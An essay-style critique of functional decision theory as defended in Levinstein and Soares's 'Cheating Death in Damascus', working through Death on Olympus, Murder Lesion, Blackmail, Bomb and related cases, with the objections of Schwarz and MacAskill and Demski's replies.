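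Lu also compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties, and the kicker has a gadget that randomizes the direction of her shot but leaves a small scar. In the first, the goalkeeper reads her movements as she kicks. The gadget stops him from predicting the shot, so CDT recommends using it. In the second, he decides which way to dive when she steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that using the gadget is pointless in the second case, and that Random Coin is like this case.

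But if the goalkeeper is that good with his eyes closed, kickers who use the gadget score half their penalties, while the others score 1%. Anyone who wanted the coin will want the gadget too, so the comparison mostly restates the disagreement. Lu concedes that causal theorists would fare badly in Ahmed's case, but blames the bizarre situation rather than the theory.

### Death on Olympus

In Random Coin, neither city is better than the coin in every state, so a version of CDT could buy the coin. Death on Olympus rules this out by making the paid option worse than either city in every state. The agent can stay in Damascus, travel to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Escaping Death is worth $1,000. If she dies on Olympus, she talks to the gods afterwards, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying there is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

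| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Levinstein and Soares call their CDT agent Carl and their FDT agent Fiona. Carl can't affect where Death is, and wherever Death is, both cities are better than Olympus, so climbing is a dominated act. Carl rules it out without needing to know how likely Death is to be in each place, goes to one of the cities, and dies with a payoff of 0.

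Fiona reasons that if her algorithm returned either city, Death would be there and she would get 0. If it returned Olympus, Death would be on Olympus and she would get 500, so she climbs. EDT also recommends climbing, because going to Olympus is good evidence that Death is there.

According to Levinstein and Soares, every standard version of CDT must forbid the climb. The only possible exception they know of is Wolfgang Spohn's version, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The two recommendations go together because removing Damascus from the table leaves Newcomb's problem with smaller prizes. Wherever Death is, going to Aleppo is then better than climbing, and it still looks better to Carl once he is sure he will go there. Yet people who go to Aleppo get 0 and people who climb get 500.

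Adding Damascus back as an option makes Carl look worse, because he now can't settle on a city, but it gives him no new reason to climb. A two-boxer can say that Fiona was lucky to find Death on Olympus, and that she would have got 1,000 instead of 500 if she had stayed in Damascus.

Levinstein and Soares say the verdicts in their cases are relatively clear, whereas intuitions about Newcomb's problem are divided. The first claim is plausible for Random Coin but doubtful for Death on Olympus, where they ask us to choose a dominated act because it goes with a better outcome, as one-boxers do in Newcomb's problem. Death on Olympus threatens more versions of CDT than Random Coin does, but it is less likely to persuade two-boxers.

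### If Death simulates you

A causal theorist might be able to take one box without giving up CDT. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that nobody could predict people's choices almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. On that view, the simulation would be conscious, and someone facing the boxes couldn't tell whether she was the real person or the simulation.

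If she is the real person, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. Assuming that the simulation cares about what the real person gets, and that she is equally likely to be either, one-boxing is better by:

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. Neal thinks two-boxing is right when a less accurate predictor relies on statistics about groups of people, even if she is accurate enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. He also doubts that anyone could simulate every person well enough to predict them reliably.

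Neal applies this argument to Newcomb's problem, not to Death. But Levinstein and Soares describe Death as effectively running a copy of Fiona in his mind, so we can infer what Neal's premises would imply on Olympus. Suppose Carl thinks he is equally likely to be the real Carl or Death's copy, whose choice determines where Death goes. If he expects the other Carl to climb, then climbing is worth 500. Going to a city is worth 499.50, the average of two outcomes:

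- if he is real, he survives in the city and gets 1,000;
- if he is the copy, he sends Death to the city and the real Carl survives on Olympus with −1.

Climbing is no longer dominated and is now ratifiable. But if Carl thinks the other Carl is equally likely to go to either city and won't climb, each city is worth $500 and climbing is worth $499.50. So CDT would recommend climbing only to someone who already thought she was likely enough to climb. In Newcomb's problem, the simulation argument favours one-boxing by half a million dollars whatever the agent expects to do, whereas on Olympus it favours climbing or not climbing by fifty cents, depending on what she expects.

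### The psychopath button

In the other two cases, a trait inclines people towards an act and also makes that act turn out badly for them, with no predictor involved. Both come from Andy Egan's "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" (2007).

In Psychopath Button, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You would like to live in a world without them, but you would much rather live with them than die. You are also quite confident that only a psychopath would press the button. EDT recommends not pressing it, because pressing is evidence that you are about to kill yourself.

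Under CDT, the choice is unstable. If you expect to refrain, you probably aren't a psychopath, so pressing looks good. If you expect to press, you probably are one, so pressing looks terrible. Levinstein and Soares assign no payoffs, but if refraining is worth 0, ridding the world of psychopaths and surviving is worth 10, and dying is worth −990, then the two acts are equally good when your credence that you are a psychopath is 1%. If you think that all and only psychopaths would press, you end up 99% confident that you will refrain.

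Egan considers Psychopath Button a counterexample to CDT. Levinstein and Soares think CDT, on Joyce's approach, gets the case nearly right, although an agent who tosses a mental coin weighted to match her equilibrium credence in pressing will still occasionally press. Joyce also permits either act at equilibrium, so the agent may press without tossing a coin.

FDT's verdict depends on what a psychopath is. Levinstein and Soares suggest that psychopaths are simply people who would act in certain ways in certain circumstances. What Fiona would do depends on her algorithm, so whether she is a psychopath depends on it too. She was born with or without the condition, and pressing the button can't make her a psychopath. But she can reason that if she pressed the button, she would be one, so she never presses it.

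They mention another way to model the case, in which psychopathy bypasses your reasoning and partly controls your actions directly. Your algorithm's output then has no bearing on whether you are a psychopath. With the payoffs above, FDT would presumably recommend pressing if fewer than 1% of people were psychopaths, so it gives the intuitive answer here only on a particular account of psychopathy.

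### The lesion and the despot

In Egan's version of Murder Lesion, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival Alfred. Missing would be worse than not shooting, and most people who shoot have a brain lesion that makes them miss. Mary is a trained shot and doesn't expect to shoot, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she did. Egan says that CDT therefore tells her to shoot, and that shooting would be irrational.

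Armendt replies that CDT recommends shooting only given Mary's initial beliefs, and recommends refraining once she expects to shoot. He also distrusts the intuition that refraining is the only rational choice, because it relies on stopping her deliberation at an arbitrary point. If she then came to expect to refrain, she would conclude that she probably doesn't have the lesion, and shooting would look better again.

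Levinstein and Soares use a version with exact figures, which Joyce discussed in 2012. Alfred is now a despot, and you care only about how your fellow citizens fare. Out of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of these, 160 can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the 800 without it, 80 shoot, and they always hit.

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

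Of the 240 shooters, 160 have the lesion. Under EDT, shooting is therefore worth (2/3 × −30) + (1/3 × 10), or about −16.7, and EDT recommends refraining.

Under CDT, your act doesn't affect whether you have the lesion. If your credence that you have it is 0.2, shooting is worth (0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 10) = 2, so it looks better at first. As you become more confident that you will shoot, your credence q that you have the lesion rises. The two acts tie when −30q + 10(1 − q) = 0, which gives q = 0.25.

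In both the 2017 workshop paper and the anonymised manuscript, *Cheating Death in Damascus* states that CDT agents will therefore shoot with 25% probability, however strong the correlation. But 0.25 is the equilibrium credence in having the lesion, not in shooting. Two thirds of shooters have the lesion, as do 40 of the 760 people who refrain, or 1 in 19. If s is your credence that you will shoot, then:

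(2/3)s + (1/19)(1 − s) = 0.25

This gives s = 9/28, or about 0.32. The figure of 25% is right only if shooting is almost perfectly correlated with the lesion. Levinstein and Soares then imagine that situation and calculate that CDT agents would average 0.25 × −30 = −7.5, while people who never shoot get 0. They call it irrational to do predictably worse.

### Why FDT shoots

Levinstein and Soares say FDT can't treat this case just as CDT does, with the algorithm's output in place of the act. FDT(P,G) is a fixed function, so a lesion can't change what it returns for given inputs. If the lesion influences what people do, it must do so in some other way, which the description of the case omits.

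Levinstein and Soares propose one way the lesion could affect whether people shoot. Everyone is born with one of two algorithms. With probability y, the first shoots automatically and the second refrains automatically. Otherwise, both do what FDT recommends. People with the lesion have the first algorithm with probability x, and people without the lesion have the second with probability x.

FDT's recommendation makes a difference only when neither automatic response occurs, which has probability 1 − y. Since y is the same for both algorithms, 20% of the people who do follow FDT's advice have the lesion. Recommending "shoot" instead of "refrain" therefore adds:

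(1 − y) × [(0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 10)] = 2 − 2y

This is positive unless y = 1, so FDT recommends shooting.

FDT's shooters will still do worse on average than people who refrain. Levinstein and Soares attribute this to "factors outside of FDT's control". Within their model, that is fair. Suppose y = 0.9 and x = 8/9. If FDT recommended refraining, 80% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it would shoot, and the population's average payoff would be −4. If FDT recommends shooting, those rates rise to 90% and 20%, but the average payoff also rises, to −3.8. People who shoot automatically, whatever FDT recommends, lower the shooters' average.

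But the new rates no longer match the case. If everyone runs one of these algorithms and FDT recommends shooting, the two shooting rates add up to 2 − y, which is at least 100%. In the case, they are 80% and 10%, which add up to only 90%. The model can reproduce those figures only if FDT recommends refraining, or if some of the population doesn't consult FDT.

A causal theorist can use the same excuse. CDT's formula is also a fixed function of its inputs, so the lesion can't change its recommendation either. If an agent in this model knows that her deliberation controls what she does, deciding to shoot is no evidence that she has the lesion. CDT then stably recommends shooting, for an expected gain of 2. Levinstein and Soares get a worse result for CDT because they keep the correlation between the lesion and shooting for the CDT agent, on the grounds that she may believe she can intervene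 directly on her act.

Their figure of −7.5 doesn't distinguish the theories either. If 20% of people have the lesion, almost all of them shoot, and almost nobody else does, the population averages about −6. In their model, a correlation that strong requires x and y to both be close to 1. FDT's followers then average about −6 as well, so if the lesion excuses FDT's result, it also excuses CDT's.

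MIRI lists Murder Lesion among the cases where CDT fails because it tracks only causal effects and ignores logical connections. That explanation works for the cases involving Death, whose prediction depends on what the agent's algorithm returns, but not for Murder Lesion, because a lesion doesn't compute anyone's decision.

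## Bomb, Procreation and the dispute over which theory does better

Levinstein and Soares chose the cases they use to defend FDT. The best-known counterexamples come from philosophers who were mainly discussing another paper, Yudkowsky and Soares's "Functional Decision Theory". Schwarz refereed that paper for a journal, which rejected it, and he later published his criticisms. William MacAskill criticized the same paper in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), though he had also read a revised version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Their objections count against Levinstein and Soares only where the two papers share the same commitments.

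### Blackmail and Procreation

In Schwarz's Blackmail, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because if your algorithm returned "refuse", the blackmailer would probably have left you alone.

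In XOR Blackmail, paying had no effect on the termites, so CDT and FDT both recommended refusing. Here paying prevents your ruin, so CDT recommends it. Whether FDT disagrees depends on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin would cost you $1,000,000 and he threatens only people he expects to pay. Being disposed to pay costs you about $1, while being disposed to refuse costs you $1,000,000 multiplied by his error rate. The disposition to refuse is therefore better only if he errs less than about once in a million times.

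Schwarz complains that you can no longer choose to escape the threat. He concedes that this is a weak objection, since neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

His other case, Procreation, uses the fact that FDT also considers what other people do when they run your algorithm. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather live miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, while a man in his position who follows CDT has none and is happier.

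This comparison gives both men a father who followed FDT. If each father had followed the same theory as his son, the CDT follower would probably not exist. But this doesn't help the FDT follower much, because he already exists whatever he decides. Levinstein and Soares don't discuss parents, but they do hold that a prediction made before your birth can depend on your algorithm. A decision your father made with the same algorithm would seem to depend on it too.

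### A bomb in the left box

MacAskill's case, Bomb, removes uncertainty about the outcome of each act. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb, and if you take Left you will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose, and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will predict your choices again.

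CDT and EDT recommend Right, and according to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If D is the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death, FDT compares:

U(Left) = −D × 10⁻²⁴

U(Right) = −100

Left is better unless D is more than $10²⁶. MacAskill says choosing Left violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act with the highest utility when you are certain what each act would bring. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory.

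Abram Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, replied to MacAskill's critique in the comments. He thinks the right standard is expected utility before you see the bomb. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, applies this standard to policies, which specify an act for every possible observation. The policy of taking Left even if you see a bomb saves you $100 in all but one of a trillion trillion cases.

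MacAskill objects that your earlier beliefs are sometimes out of date. If you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but have since found that you prefer hummus, you should choose hummus. Demski answers that UDT also recommends hummus, because the best policy from the start was to eat whichever you turned out to prefer.

He also compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and concludes that it was a bad bet. But the gambler has already lost, while you can still take Right and live. Another commenter, who worked at MIRI and had edited the Damascus paper, gives a closer parallel. A predictor bets her $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. If you win, she pays only if she predicted that you would have paid after losing. Someone who always pays gains 50 cents per bet on average, and someone who backs out after losing gains nothing. Yet under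 Guaranteed Payoffs you should back out once you have lost. MacAskill can agree that it is good to be someone who pays and still deny that paying is rational after losing.

Another commenter asks what the simulated you saw. If it saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, so a real bomb means that the predictor made a mistake, and even UDT recommends Right. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. You should then take Right if you care only about yourself, because Left will kill you if you are real, and if you are the simulation, you will cease to exist whatever you choose. UDT can't give this answer because it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person is you. The commenter thinks this is a problem for a theory of human choice, since people plausibly have such selfish values, but not for a theory meant for AI systems.

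### Whether Levinstein and Soares must take Left

*Cheating Death in Damascus* doesn't discuss a case like Bomb, but its treatment of XOR Blackmail leads to the same advice. The homeowner is holding the letter when she decides, yet Levinstein and Soares calculate her expected utility over four states of the world, including two in which the predictor never sent it. If you treat the bomb as they treat the letter, you also include the states in which Left is empty. Those states are overwhelmingly likely if your algorithm returns "Left", so you take Left.

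They can't avoid this just by setting the algorithm's output and then discarding the states that conflict with what the agent sees. In XOR Blackmail, the house would be sound in the remaining states if she pays and infested if she refuses, so FDT would recommend paying, which is the same mistake EDT makes.

Another repair would work, in which the homeowner first uses the letter to update her credence in termites and then holds both the letter and that credence fixed while she compares outputs. Refusing would still be better by $1,000. An agent who reasoned this way in Bomb would hold the bomb fixed and take Right. None of the verdicts in the Damascus paper would change. She would still take one box in Newcomb's problem, where she can't see what the opaque box contains, and climb Olympus, where she doesn't know Death's location.

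But the repair would give up a verdict Yudkowsky and Soares want. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, they recommend taking only the large one even when you can see the million. An agent who treated the million as fixed would take both. Bomb is therefore a serious problem for FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, and for the calculation Levinstein and Soares give, but not for the main argument of the Damascus paper.

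### What a prediction depends on

MacAskill also argues that FDT recommends two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor could forecast your choice without running your algorithm, for example by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT would then treat the link between the forecast and your choice as a mere correlation, and recommend taking both boxes.

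*Cheating Death in Damascus* is inconsistent about whether a predictor's reliability is enough to make its prediction depend on your algorithm. Levinstein and Soares say that if Death is reliable, his decision depends on your algorithm's output "regardless of the means he employs". But in their eye-colour case, where FDT recommends two-boxing, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes. The predictor is therefore as accurate about those people as the one in their Newcomb's problem, so reliability can't be enough for dependence. They acknowledge in a note that they need a general theory of when a prediction depends on an algorithm, though they think conditional probabilities can reveal part of the answer.

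Those probabilities do settle the eye-colour case. An agent who knows that she has blue eyes knows that the opaque box is empty whatever she does, so even EDT recommends taking both boxes. The same is true of an English agent who knows her nationality. In cases like these, FDT and EDT give different recommendations only if the predictor uses a trait that the agent doesn't know she has.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) gives such a case. A gene is 99.9% correlated with two-boxing. One predictor tests for the gene. Another simulates you, but her simulation is wrong for exactly those people whose choice doesn't match their gene, so the two predictors always make the same prediction. FDT supposedly recommends two-boxing with the first predictor and one-boxing with the second, though it seems absurd that the method of prediction should matter.

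A functional decision theorist can ask what would have happened if your algorithm had returned the other act. Your gene would have been the same. If the simulation's forecast would also have been the same, FDT recommends two-boxing with both predictors. If the forecast would have been different, the two predictors agree only about what people actually do, and treating them differently is less absurd. But the theorist can't determine which is true without an account of counterpossibles, which FDT lacks.

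Demski is sympathetic to MacAskill's worry, and thinks FDT may recommend two-boxing more often than it should. He thinks a future account of counterpossibles must address this, but doesn't see it as a reason to abandon the project. Dependence might also be partial. If a tenth of Scots, including you, choose as they do because of a fairy tale they all read as children, then supposing that you choose differently may mean supposing that the others do too, which could slightly shift a forecast based on nationality.

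Partial dependence also matters for MacAskill's objection about sharp jumps. Suppose a physical process, such as a lesion, both inclines people to take one box and causes money to appear in it. FDT recommends two-boxing. If someone instead examines the process, predicts your choice and fills the box accordingly, FDT presumably recommends one-boxing. These two cases can be connected by a series in which the intermediary understands slightly more each time. A trivial change somewhere in the series must then reverse FDT's recommendation.

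Demski and the MIRI editor reply that any theory that picks the best option will have jumps. If one hotel gradually raises its price, at some point you will switch to its competitor, but at that point you hardly care which hotel you stay in. If dependence were all or nothing, the value of taking one box would jump by about a million dollars. If dependence comes in degrees, the two options tie when your output changes the probability of the million by 0.001, which is worth exactly the $1,000 you would give up. The reply therefore works only if there are degrees of dependence, which FDT can't yet measure.

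MacAskill's deepest objection applies even to perfect copies. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the first shows none, and vice versa. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator runs a different algorithm, which works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, the two calculators run the same algorithm and write the answer differently. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. Whether a predictor has simulated you would then depend on how someone chooses to interpret her machine.

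One commenter answers that the difference in notation is harmless because you can translate one calculator's answers into the other's. That deals with the minus signs, but it doesn't limit which translations to allow. MacAskill points out that on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once. If some part of the American economy happened to run the same algorithm as you, then supposing that your algorithm gave a different output would mean supposing that the economy was different too. Demski agrees that a good theory must rule this out. But he believes that whether an organism suffers depends on which computations are running, so he thinks there must be facts about which ones are. That gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to expect a solution, but it doesn't provide one.

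### What "better" means

Levinstein and Soares say in their abstract that FDT agents "outperform" CDT and EDT agents when, for example, there are accurate predictors. Whether that is true depends on how you measure performance.

CDT agents often do better than FDT agents when both face the same choice in the same circumstances. In Blackmail, CDT agents pay $1 and avoid ruin. In Bomb, they pay $100 and live. Schwarz prefers roughly this test, which compares results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they arose. Demski would also count the threats and bombs that an FDT agent never faces.

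You could instead ask which theory an engineer should give an agent to use throughout its life. Schwarz concedes that, in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better with FDT, but he would rather build a CDT agent who cares about others and has a vengeful streak. Caring as much about your twin's prison sentence as your own makes cooperation the better choice under CDT, and enough pride makes it rational to refuse a blackmailer.

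The best design also depends on what the agent will encounter. Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. You again face a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one, but the demon has put a million in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes in the *original* problem. Everyone should now take both, which gets committed one-boxers $1,000 and committed two-boxers $1,001,000. A commenter replies that people often reward those they expect to be trustworthy, as in Newcomb's problem, whereas demons who punish them are rare. That is a reasonable point about which dispositions are useful, but it makes FDT's advantage depend on which kinds of predictors are common.

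Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by claiming only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves, or would behave, in the problem at hand. Newcomb's Revenge isn't fair by this definition, because the demon rewards a choice in a different problem. But Schwarz points out that the definition doesn't specify what kind of dependence matters. If correlation is enough, EDT will often do better than FDT. If only causal influence counts, Newcomb's problem isn't fair either, since the agent can't influence what is in the opaque box. Demski agrees that the FDT paper should have defined fairness rigorously, and thinks it could have done so using standard game theory.

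He also argues that CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT if they could pick which theory to follow in future problems, whereas FDT agents would keep their own. MacAskill answers that a theory can be useful to follow without being the correct standard for judging acts. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better if she also follows rules of thumb about her queen and rooks. Under his alternative, "global" CDT, you assess acts and character separately by their effects. Defecting against your twin can then be the right act even if it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates.

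In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors rank decision theories without saying what it means for one to perform well. He cites Levinstein and Soares's statement that EDT gets Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus right while CDT gets them wrong, and criticises Joyce's defence of two-boxing on the same grounds. He measures a theory's performance by the average utility that would result if a policy-maker got a whole population to follow it.

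In Newcomb's problem, let x be the small prize and z the large one. Let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing from people who follow CDT than from people who follow a one-boxing theory such as EDT. Switching the population from EDT to CDT then gains each person x and costs them zΔ on average, so CDT does better if:

Δ < x/z

With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold for Δ is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at traits that the theory doesn't affect, Δ is zero and CDT does better. If the theory completely determines her forecast, Δ is 1 and one-boxing does better. Sjölander assumes that people have accurate beliefs and that theories that recommend the same act lead to the same forecasts.

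He doesn't test FDT separately, but 0.001 is also the degree of dependence at which FDT switches from two boxes to one. An FDT agent who judged the dependence correctly would therefore do as well on this measure as the better of the other two. Causal theorists can accept this. They can agree that a policy-maker should teach people to take one box, and still say that someone standing in front of the boxes should take both.

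### Reception

Few academic philosophers have adopted FDT. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* puts the number of academic decision theorists who accept it at zero, after correcting an earlier statement that Levinstein was one of them. This figure is the author's impression, not a survey result. FDT has more support in the rationalist community, which is centred on the website LessWrong, and among AI alignment researchers, some of whom want to know how an artificial agent should make decisions. MacAskill wrote his critique partly because academic decision theorists had said little in public about a theory that rationalists took very seriously.

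A proposal from July 2026 is meant to reconcile the two groups by treating FDT and UDT as theories of commitment. Nearly everyone agrees that you should, if you can, commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who can predict you. Under the proposal, you make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been best to have committed to. You then act as an FDT agent would, even in Bomb, without having to claim that Left is the rational choice once you see the bomb.

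This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but it leaves open what you should do if you never made the commitment. Schwarz says of binding in general that a person who has bound herself makes no decision when the time comes and only carries out her plan. But Levinstein and Soares present FDT as a theory of rational action that tells an agent which act to perform, so they could accept the proposal only by giving up the claim that FDT is a rival to CDT.
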